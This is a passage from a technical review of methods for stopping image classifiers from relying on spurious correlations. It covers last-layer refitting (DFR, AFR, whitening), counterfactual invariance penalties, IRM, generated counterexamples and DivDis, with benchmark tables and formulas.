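| DFR, last layer fitted to validation images | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| DFR, last layer fitted to training images | 90.2 | 97.0 | 80.7 | 90.6 |
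| The same, but the extractor never saw the minority images | 89.9 | 94.3 | 89.0 | 91.6 |

The standard version, in the second row, performs about as well as group DRO, whose published results are 91.4% and 88.9%. It needs group labels only on the validation set, but it uses those images for both fitting and tuning, whereas group DRO uses them only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues defend this by arguing that nearly every competing method tunes on group-labelled images, and that anyone who has such images should also use them to improve the classifier.

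On CelebA, leaving images of blond men out of the feature extractor's training raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0%. This is probably because a network fits its training images so closely that their features differ from those of new images, so a last layer fitted to those features is tested on a different distribution. Plots of the Waterbirds features show this shift for the minority groups only when the extractor was trained on them. These results suggest keeping some minority images out of the extractor's training.

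How the refit balances the groups also seems to matter. When the researchers kept all the validation images and drew from each group equally often, worst-group accuracy was 89.2% on Waterbirds but only 67.7% on CelebA. This is consistent with subsampling working better than reweighting in networks that can fit every training image. But DFR also differs from this variant in its penalty and averaging, so subsampling may not explain the whole gap.

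DFR's performance depends fairly little on the quality of the original classifier. With ten times the usual $\ell_2$ penalty, ERM scored 24.1% on Waterbirds, and training a new last layer on the same network raised that to 88.0%. Retraining the last two layers instead of only the last did not improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which was 93.1% either way. Training all the layers from scratch on the small balanced set gave 35.6%.

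### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Researchers can also obtain images without the correlation by editing photographs instead of using group labels. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, and an edited version that places each object on a random background. They refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to either the original photographs or the edited ones.

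With the last layer fitted to the original photographs, accuracy was 92% for objects on black backgrounds and 86% for objects on random backgrounds. Fitting it to the edited images improved both. The researchers also placed each test object on seven other backgrounds, and the share of predictions that stayed the same rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. The share of images on random backgrounds that the network classified by the background fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. Accuracy on the original photographs dropped slightly, as expected when the background is informative, but refitting the layer on original and edited images together preserved most of that accuracy.

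Reliance on texture was harder to correct. ImageNet networks tend to classify an image by texture when texture and shape point to different classes. "Shape bias" is the share of decisions that follow the shape. Stylised ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph with that of a painting or similar image, so texture no longer indicates the class. The figures below are percentages.

| What the researchers trained, and on what | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
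|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ImageNet | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| New last layer, stylised images | 34.0 | 65.1 |
| New last layer, both | 30.6 | 74.5 |
| Whole network, stylised images | 81.4 | 60.3 |
| Whole network, both | 34.7 | 74.6 |

Refitting the last layer to stylised images raised shape bias by 12.6 points but lowered accuracy by 10.9. Refitting it to both stylised and ordinary images raised shape bias by 9.2 points and lowered accuracy by only 1.5. No refit came near the 81.4% shape bias of a network trained entirely on stylised images. Either the ImageNet features contain much less information about shape than that network's features, or they contain it in a form that a linear layer cannot isolate.

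### Are the features of specialised methods any better?

If group DRO gives a network better core features than ERM does, it should still have higher worst-group accuracy after both networks get a new last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used DFR to test this. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After the last layers were refit on the same balanced images, it was 91.1% with the ERM features and 90.0% with the group DRO features.

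Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA, satellite photographs, chest X-rays and two text datasets, and added methods that reweight the loss by group or class. After the refit, no specialised method improved on ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset. They conclude that these methods mostly weight the features better rather than learn better features.

Their conclusion applies to methods that change how much each image counts in the loss, used on networks that start from pretrained weights. It may not hold for methods that impose a condition on the features themselves. The comparison also would not reveal an improvement in features that only a nonlinear classifier could use.

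Other choices affected the features more than the training method did. Pretraining had a large effect, while strong regularisation brought no significant gain on most datasets, although group DRO depends on it. Across networks, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with accuracy on the ordinary test distribution. With ConvNeXt, a newer pretrained architecture, ERM followed by DFR reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On the satellite photographs, where the task is to recognise 62 types of building and land use in different parts of the world, the highest worst-group accuracy was only 50%. Unlike birds and faces, satellite views hardly resemble the photographs in ImageNet, so the network has to learn more of its features from the task itself.

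### A test with skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) test DFR on a harder problem in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* The task is to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs from a public medical archive. A coloured patch is stuck to the skin in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign images and in none of the 2,513 malignant ones, so a network can learn to classify any lesion with a patch as benign.

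DFR needs images from all four groups, but there were no photographs of malignant lesions with patches. The researchers created this group by pasting patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
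| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| All test images | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one on which ERM does worst. By the usual definition in this literature, the lowest accuracy in any group, DFR reached only 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch had become the worst group.

Much of the change may be due to class imbalance rather than the patch. ERM was about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so the patch hardly explains its errors on them. A more likely cause is that only 12% of the training images are malignant. A last layer fitted to equal numbers of both classes will output "malignant" more often, regardless of how it uses the patch. That would produce both the gain on malignant lesions and the loss of 16.6 points on benign lesions without a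 patch.

A classifier that ignored the patch would not be 12.8 points more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch (98.6%) than on those without one. The patches on malignant lesions were all pasted in, while those on benign lesions are real. The new last layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches as a sign of malignancy, which would be a new shortcut.

Le and colleagues also examined individual features with activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image to which a feature responds. DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the discarded features responded to the patch, and some of the remaining ones responded only to the lesion. Other remaining features responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't. DFR can't fix such a feature by changing its weight, because a single weight can't keep the response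 to the lesion and remove the response to the patch. The researchers caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that findings from one dataset may not hold for others.

### Refitting the last layer with fewer labels

DFR requires a group label for every image in the refit. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace these labels with the errors of the ERM network, much as JTT does. Their method, AFR, withholds part of the training set from the first stage and then refits the last layer to it. Image $i$ has the weight

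$$\omega_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_j}},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of withheld images in class $y$, and $\gamma \ge 0$ controls how much the errors count. With $\gamma = 0$ the weights only balance the classes.

For example, suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 for a waterbird on land and 0.95 for a waterbird on water. At $\gamma = 4.4$, the first image has $e^{4.4 \times 0.85} \approx 42$ times the weight of the second. In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues, this value of $\gamma$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to the 25% each that DFR imposes. AFR still uses validation group labels to choose $\gamma$. It also gives high weight to mislabelled images, which is why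 it lost so much accuracy in the label-noise experiments of Jo and colleagues.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that refitting the last layer to withheld images with the two classes balanced already helps. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), reduces the number of class labels needed by adjusting the last layer on a small selection of withheld images and labeling only those. In the most successful version, these are images on which the final network disagrees with a copy from earlier in training. The idea is that the early copy relies on the shortcut, while the final network has also fitted some of the exceptions, so their disagreements should include many minority images. SELF came close to DFR without any group labels for the refit and with fewer than 3% of the class labels in the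 withheld set.

It was unclear why a refit should help when the withheld images come from the same skewed source as the rest. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) report measurements that did not support their first hypothesis, neural collapse, which did not seem to occur within the usual training time on four standard datasets. In neural collapse, the feature vectors of all training images in a class converge towards a common mean. Majority images would have dominated that mean, and a refit on images outside the training set would have avoided the resulting bias.

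The evidence favoured a simpler explanation, that the withheld set has a better balance of groups. When Hill and colleagues gave it the same balance as the training set, the refit did not improve on ERM. Balancing the classes can change the balance of the groups without group labels. In CelebA, blond men are 0.9% of the training images but have 2.9% of the weight once both classes count equally. On Waterbirds, class balancing doubles the share of waterbirds on land to 2.5%, but the background still agrees with the label 95% of the time, so there is less to gain. By this account, AFR and class-balanced refitting do indirectly what DFR does with group labels, and the refit itself adds no robustness.

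### Removing or rescaling features

Another approach is to discard suspect features before the refit. NeuronTune, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for features that are stronger when the network is wrong. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, describe its score for feature $j$ and class $y$ as

$$s_{yj} = \operatorname{median}_{\text{wrong}} |h_{ij}| \;-\; \operatorname{median}_{\text{right}} |h_{ij}|,$$

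where $h_{ij}$ is the value of the feature for image $i$, and the medians are over the misclassified and the correctly classified images of the class. A feature that responds to forest would have high values for misclassified waterbirds and low values for the others. The method removes every feature whose score exceeds a threshold for at least one class, and it needs no group labels. It depends on the same separation of features as DFR. If one feature responds to both the lesion and the patch, removing it discards information about the lesion too.

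Holstege and colleagues' own proposal is to rescale the features instead. Their starting point is again the tendency of weakly penalised logistic regression towards the separating classifier with the smallest weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to have a given effect on the score, so this classifier favours it. To make this precise, let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along their $k$-th principal direction, and let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1. The squared size of the original weights is then

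$$\lVert w \rVert_2^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Using a direction with variance 25 incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty for using one with variance 1 to the same extent. Whitening removes this advantage. It centres the features, removes the correlations between them and gives every direction variance 1. In practice, Holstege and colleagues use an adjusted estimate of the variances, because dividing by a variance close to zero would magnify noise.

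They fitted last layers to unprocessed, standardised and whitened features of ERM networks. They weighted the classes equally and chose the penalty by class-balanced validation accuracy, so the procedure used no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening gave worst-group accuracy 13.5 points higher than unprocessed features and 23.6 points higher than standardisation, which rescales each feature separately and leaves the correlations in place. Whitening also gave a significant improvement on CelebA but not on the text dataset MultiNLI. They suggest that negation words, the spurious attribute in that dataset, may not be a "simple" feature in this sense.

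Adding whitening to DFR and AFR improved both methods on Waterbirds and made no significant difference on the other datasets. The Waterbirds result does not apply directly to the original DFR experiments because the setups differed. The validation set in this study was as skewed as the training set and contained only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced fit used 52 images, compared with about 500 in the original experiments. The study also used a different penalty, the sum of squared weights.

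Whitening rests on the premise that the spurious attribute produces the larger variation in the features. It also needs some images that break the correlation, as a theorem in the same paper implies. The theorem concerns a core feature and a spurious feature with the same relative noise variance $\sigma^2$, plus more noise features than there are images. If the spurious attribute agrees with the label with probability $\kappa$, and $\rho = 2\kappa - 1$, the contributions of the two features to the score after whitening approach

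$$\text{core: } \frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad \text{spurious: } \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}.$$

The original scale of the spurious feature no longer affects the contributions. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 90% agreement, the core feature contributes 0.97 and the spurious feature 0.02, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the core feature. As the agreement approaches 100%, both contributions approach $1/(2+\sigma^2)$, or about one half. Whitening then stops the classifier from favoring the spurious feature but doesn't make it favor the core feature.

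## What does counterfactual invariance demand, and how is it enforced?

Imagine a photograph of a mallard on a lake, and another of the same mallard, in the same pose, in front of a forest. A classifier that uses only the bird would give the same output for both. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this requirement into a definition. Let $Z$ be the attribute that should not affect the output, here the background, and let $X(z)$ be the image that would have resulted if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability 1,

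$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Counterfactual invariance is a condition on single images, whereas worst-group accuracy is an average over many. It compares a classifier's outputs on two images of the same bird against different backgrounds, but an ordinary photograph shows its bird against only one. Waterbirds images are composites, so each bird could be pasted onto a second scene, but with ordinary photographs nobody can check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a statistical independence that every invariant classifier must satisfy and that can be tested on observed images. The test needs a record of $Z$ for each image, which group labels provide.

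### Which independence follows from which causal graph

The right independence condition depends on the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the anti-causal graph, the label causes the image, as when a bird's species determines its shape and plumage. In the causal graph, the image causes the label, as when people rate how attractive a face is from a photograph. In both graphs, $Z$ also affects the image, and $Z$ and the label can be correlated without either causing the other. This correlation may come from confounding, where $Z$ and the label share a cause, or from selection, where an image's chance of entering the dataset depends on both. Waterbirds is anti-causal with selection, because the researchers decided how often each kind of bird would appear on each background.

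Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant classifier satisfies the following conditions:

| Direction | Source of the correlation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes image | Confounding or selection | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Image causes label | Confounding, no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Image causes label | Selection, no confounding, and the correlation is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

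Unconditional independence, $f(X) \perp Z$, means that the outputs have the same distribution for every value of $Z$. Conditional independence, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, requires this only among images with the same label. A correlation is purely spurious if, once we know $Z$ and the part of the image that $Z$ does not affect, the rest of the image adds no information about the label.

An invariant classifier can use only the part of the image that the background does not affect, the bird, so its outputs are independent of the background whenever the bird is. In the anti-causal graph, a bird's appearance is related to its background only because both are related to its class, so the two are independent among waterbirds alone. In the confounded causal graph, the unaffected part of the image and the confounder are separate causes of the label. They are independent across all images but become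 dependent among images with the same label. For example, if a face has a high rating that its features do not suggest, the other cause probably contributed.

The causal direction between image and label can be hard to determine. If a pneumonia label records a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, the image causes the label, but if it records a laboratory test, the disease causes both the test result and the image. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) shows that observed data are not in general enough to determine whether an attribute is an effect of the label, shares a cause with it or is related to it through selection, so someone has to supply that knowledge. The paper also proves that no single independence condition is valid for all of these cases.

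### What the wrong condition does to a perfect bird classifier

A classifier that labels every image in the Waterbirds training set correctly outputs "waterbird" for 1,057 of the 1,241 images with water in the background (85.2%) and for 56 of the 3,554 with land (1.6%). It violates the unconditional condition because these rates differ. It meets the conditional one because it outputs "waterbird" for all waterbirds and no landbirds, whatever the background.

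A classifier can satisfy the unconditional condition only by making mistakes, because it has to output "waterbird" for the same share of images on both backgrounds. It makes the fewest mistakes by lowering the share on water to 1.6%, which means misclassifying about 1,037 waterbirds on water. Its accuracy on the training set is therefore at most 78.4%, compared with 76.8% for a classifier that outputs "landbird" for every image.

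To enforce a condition during training, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty that measures how far the network is from satisfying it. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two distributions differ. Take a family $\Omega$ of functions that each assign a score to an output. For each function, compute the average score under both distributions and subtract one from the other. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in the family gives:

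$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{\omega \in \Omega} \big( \mathbb{E}_{P}[\omega] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\omega] \big).$$

If the family is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. In practice, a kernel $k$ measures the similarity of two outputs, and the squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. For a binary attribute and label, the two penalties are

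$$\text{marginal: } \ \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0),\, P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1)\big),$$

$$\text{conditional: } \ \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0, Y{=}y),\, P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1, Y{=}y)\big).$$

Training then minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times one penalty. If the functions in $\Omega$ may take any values between 0 and 1, the MMD of two sets of yes-or-no outputs is the difference between their shares of "yes". Three simple rules then have these penalties on the Waterbirds training set:

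| Rule | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 0.84 | 0 |
| Background only | 1 | 2 |
| Always "landbird" | 0 | 0 |

The marginal penalty is nearly the same for the bird rule and the background rule, and it is lower for the constant rule than for either. The conditional penalty distinguishes the bird rule from the background rule, but it too is zero for a constant output, so $\lambda$ must not be so large that the penalty outweighs the loss. Veitch and colleagues found that too strong a penalty on MultiNLI produced a network with the same output for every input and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

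Their experiments all use text. In one, they altered common words such as "the" in anti-causal product reviews so that the words carried information about $Z$, then changed $Z$ to see whether the prediction flipped. With the conditional penalty, the share of predictions that flipped fell to 1.4%. The lowest share with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties severely reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal review task, the marginal penalty made the network more sensitive to the change than it was with no penalty.

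### Evidence from images

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) tests a related method on photographs and X-rays. The method requires an auxiliary label, a record of $Z$, for training and tuning but not when the classifier is in use. The paper assumes the anti-causal graph, for which the conditional penalty would be correct. But that penalty compares the two backgrounds within each class, and a training batch may contain too few images of a class for this comparison. If a class makes up 10% of the data, for example, a batch of 16 images contains about two from that class.

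They avoid the problem by first weighting the images so that label and attribute become independent, after which the marginal penalty is also correct. An image with label $y$ and attribute $z$ has the weight

$$u(y, z) = \frac{P(Y{=}y)\,P(Z{=}z)}{P(Y{=}y,\, Z{=}z)}.$$

At the proportions of the original Waterbirds training set, this gives weights of 14.7 for waterbirds on land, 5.2 for landbirds on water, 0.78 for landbirds on land and 0.27 for waterbirds on water. Waterbirds then make up 23.2% of the total weight on each background, so a perfect bird classifier meets the unconditional independence condition. The network minimises the weighted loss plus a weighted MMD penalty on its feature vectors. The weight is undefined for an empty group, so the method cannot handle complete correlation between bird type and background.

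The penalty can overfit, because features that look alike for both backgrounds on the training images may differ on new images. Makar and colleagues therefore discard every model whose MMD on validation images differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest. They also prove that if the MMD between the feature distributions is at most $\tau$ on the weighted distribution, the features determine the label, and $\Omega$ satisfies a technical condition, then the expected loss rises by at most $2\tau$ when the correlation between label and attribute changes.

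One experiment used a custom version of Waterbirds, with gulls and warblers pasted onto scenes picked for clarity. Bird and background matched in 90% of images. Over 20 repetitions, the weighted penalty gave the best results, especially when the correlation in the test images differed greatly from the one in training. Most of the improvement came from using it during training. The conditional penalty did less well.

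The chest X-ray experiment is closer to practice. The task was to detect pneumonia in scans from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the spurious attribute. Makar and colleagues selected the training scans so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random scan with pneumonia scores higher than a random scan without it, so 0.5 is chance. The second column gives results for scans in which half of each sex had pneumonia.

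| Training method | Same correlation as in training | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Marginal penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The gain of 0.13 over ordinary training probably overstates the benefit. Ordinary training should do well when the correlation persists, but it scored only 0.71 in that case, and its standard error over five runs was above 0.06 in both columns. Adding the penalty to weighting raised accuracy by 0.06 without the correlation and reduced accuracy by 0.01 with it. Accuracy with the conditional penalty was almost constant but lower, which Makar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating that penalty from small batches.

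Kaur and colleagues compared constraints on MNIST digits. When the correlation between colour and label changed at test time, a constraint derived from the causal graph reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 30.9% for ERM, 29.7% for a marginal MMD penalty and 29.4% for a conditional one. The two MMD penalties used the training environment as $Z$, while the graph-based constraint used the colour itself, so the gap reflects the additional colour labels as well as the choice of graph. When colour and rotation both changed, the graph-based method reached 54.1% and ERM reached 25.2%.

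### What invariance guarantees when the correlation changes

Veitch and colleagues also prove a theorem about target distributions. It assumes that training and target distributions have the same causal graph and the same class proportions, and that they differ only in the confounder's distribution or in the selection of images. The loss must be squared error or cross-entropy. One of these conditions must also hold:

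- The label causes the image.
- The image causes the label, there is no confounding, and the correlation is purely spurious.
- The image causes the label, there is no selection, the correlation is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to that of the image.

The invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss in training then also has the lowest expected loss on the target among all invariant classifiers. For the anti-causal graph, the reason is visible in the formula for the expected loss,

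$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)] = \sum_y P(Y{=}y)\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), y) \mid Y{=}y].$$

If $f$ is invariant, the last factor depends only on what birds of class $y$ look like, which is the same in both distributions. The Waterbirds test set nearly meets the condition on class proportions, since about 22% of its images show waterbirds, compared with 23% of the training images.

The theorem compares invariant classifiers only with one another. A classifier that uses the background can still do better on a target where the correlation persists. The invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case loss of all classifiers only if the correlation is purely spurious and every attribute value that occurs does so with more than one label. Complete correlation violates the second condition. Veitch and colleagues also note that their penalties discard more information than necessary if the core feature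 and $Z$ have a common cause of their own.

### When the data come from several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the record of $Z$ with a record of the environment, such as the hospital or nature reserve, that each image comes from. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, state its aim as finding features $\Phi(X)$ for which $P(Y \mid \Phi(X), E{=}e)$ is the same in every environment $e$. If the background matches the bird in 95% of one reserve's images and 80% of another's, the background fails this test. IRM enforces it approximately by minimising

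$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(f) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_w R^e(w \cdot f)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big),$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. The gradient is zero when a slight rescaling of the network's output would not lower the loss there. A classifier that relies on the background would benefit from a larger scale in the first reserve and a smaller one in the second, so it incurs a penalty.

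Like ZIN, IRM works only if the shortcut's relationship with the label differs between environments. If the background matched the label 95% of the time in both reserves, IRM would treat it as invariant. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that, for a related penalty in a simple linear model, the penalty on using the shortcut is proportional to the square of the difference in its strength between environments. Chen and colleagues show that if an algorithm has inferred the groups that serve as environments, every predictive combination of spurious features must have a relationship with the label that differs between groups, and class proportions must be equal. Makar and colleagues object that a neural network can be flexible enough to satisfy IRM's objective without being robust. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, IRM reached 50.0% accuracy,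 better than ERM's 30.9% but no better than guessing between two classes.

### Independence without invariance

A classifier can satisfy the right independence condition and still violate the definition of counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example with two coin flips, which can be adapted to birds. Suppose half the birds in each group face left. A classifier outputs "waterbird" for birds that face left on water or right on land, and "landbird" for the others. Within each class, it outputs "waterbird" half the time on either background, so the conditional penalty is zero. But changing only the background of an image always flips the classifier's output.

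Counterfactual invariance requires the same output for the same bird on either background, but the penalty only compares distributions of outputs. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often the output of a non-constant binary classifier changes with $Z$. High accuracy does limit this if the birds on both backgrounds are otherwise alike, because whenever a change of background flips the output, one of the two outputs is wrong. A classifier that correctly labels 95% of waterbirds on each background can therefore flip for at most 10% of them. The independence penalty is most useful together with a low loss in every group, and it guarantees little about the images the classifier gets wrong.

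One can also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that $Z$, the attribute to be ignored, does not affect. If $Z$ affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. Waterbirds allows a useful invariant classifier because its images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so changing the background leaves the bird itself unchanged. In an ordinary photograph, the surroundings also alter the light on the bird, so exact invariance may be too strict a requirement.

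### Generating the missing images

If a program can produce the mallard in front of a forest, training can enforce counterfactual invariance directly. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) describes a method in which a generative model changes one variable in the image, and training penalizes the network if its prediction of a variable that should be unaffected also changes. This avoids the gap between independence and invariance, but the method depends on the generated images.

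Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, need to know only where the object is. Let $r$ be a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $x$ the image and $\hat{x}$ the replacement pixels. They create two kinds of image:

$$x_{\text{factual}} = r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot \hat{x}, \qquad x_{\text{counterfactual}} = (1 - r) \odot x + r \odot \hat{x}.$$

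The factual image keeps the bird and its label but has a different background. The counterfactual image keeps the background and removes the bird. Training lowers the probability of the original label on the counterfactual image with the loss $-\log(1 - P(y \mid x_{\text{counterfactual}}))$. The mask that removes the bird has to be a rectangle, because a bird-shaped hole would reveal what had been there.

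The Waterbirds results give separate accuracies for test images with the usual pairing of bird and background and for those with the pairing reversed. The reversed-pairing accuracy combines both minority groups, so it is not worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Usual pairing | Reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| With noise as new background | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| With bird removed, hole filled by a generative network | 95.2 | 85.6 |
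| With both | 94.8 | 89.6 |
| With both, and a penalty on sensitivity to pixels outside the bird | 94.8 | 90.6 |

Poorer fillings reduced accuracy on the reversed pairing, which fell to 73.2% when noise replaced the bird and 71.7% when shuffled pixels did, both below ordinary training. The gains from removing the bird may also come from an opposite bias. With only two classes, "not a waterbird" amounts to "landbird", so an empty lake teaches the network to associate water with landbirds. This would offset the original bias and explain the lower accuracy on the usual pairing. Consistent with this explanation, a loss that encouraged equal probabilities on empty scenes did little to remove the spurious correlation.

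The improvement was smaller on photographs from wildlife cameras. At locations absent from the training set, the area under the ROC curve was 70.2% with ordinary training, 72.3% with the best combination of generated images, and 74.0% with both generated images and the pixel penalty. The standard deviations were between one and three points. The method assumes that the shortcut lies outside the object. If the shortcut is the object's own colour or texture, somebody has to identify it and generate images that vary it.

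Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs neither masks nor the name of the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, start from a trained classifier and repeat these steps:

1. For each training image, a generative model makes a small, realistic change that causes the classifier to switch to another class.
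2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it has not, the new image joins the training set with the original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls an image from step 1 a true counterfactual if the change affects a causal feature, and a false one if it affects a confounding feature. For example, if the change turns a blond woman into a blond man and the classifier switches to "not blond", the counterfactual is false. It also provides an image for the smallest CelebA group, blond men.

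Bender and colleagues tested CFKD with 1,000 training images on four of their five datasets, at a correlation of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first dataset below, the label is the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the second, the label is smiling and the shortcut is a copyright tag. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals. The follicle images come from rat ovaries, with stage of development as the label and size as the shortcut. The figures are average accuracies across the four groups, in per cent, which can hide low accuracy in the worst group.

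| Dataset | Original classifier | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 83.9 |

Bender and colleagues consider CFKD to be at a disadvantage here because the other methods had perfect group labels. But CFKD also had an advantage, because its teacher in these experiments was another network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation, and the other methods had no access to that data. The teacher supplied information about the core feature that the labelled images lacked, which explains how CFKD could still work on the first two datasets when the correlation was complete.

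A human teacher needs to recognise the defining feature, but not to know the shortcut in advance. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. This improved the classifier, though less than the network teacher did. A teacher that answered at random reduced accuracy to chance.

The generator has to meet stricter demands. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains that its changes must be visible, unlike the faint noise that can also change a classifier's prediction, and that each image should ideally change only one concept. With a different generator, CFKD's accuracy on Camelyon17 fell from 78.7% to between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than the original classifier's. Changing only one concept is particularly difficult when attributes are correlated. *Towards Fast and Disentangled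 Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some fast generators change hair colour and gender together. Such a generator turns a blond woman into a dark-haired man, which adds another majority image and leaves the group of blond men as small as before.

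## What do unlabelled images from the test distribution add?

Images of birds on unusual backgrounds can come from a generative model or from the place where the classifier will be used. Nature reserves and hospitals, for instance, often have plenty of unlabelled images. If the spurious correlation is weaker there, the bird rule and the background rule will give different answers for some of these images, such as one of a waterbird on land. Those images show that there are two rules to choose between, although without labels they can't show which answer is right.

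Lee and colleagues built *Diversify and Disambiguate*, or DivDis for short, on this idea. It looks for a few members of the ε-optimal set that differ on the target images, and then uses a few labels to choose one. The network has a single feature extractor and several last layers, called heads, usually two. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

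The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i)$ is the usual classification loss of head $i$ on the labelled training images, so every head has to fit the labels. The mutual information $I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j)$ measures how strongly the predictions of two heads depend on each other on the unlabelled target images. The last term compares the class proportions in a head's target predictions with proportions $p(y)$ that the user sets, for example those in the training data. Without this term, a head could make the mutual information zero by predicting "landbird" for every target image, because a constant prediction is independent of the other head's predictions.

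If DivDis only rewarded disagreement, one head could rely on the background and the other could output the opposite class on every target image, so both would use the background. DivDis instead minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which is as high for such a pair as for two identical heads, because each prediction determines the other. This pushes the heads towards statistical independence, in which knowing one head's prediction doesn't help to predict the other's.

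### Mutual information between a bird head and a background head

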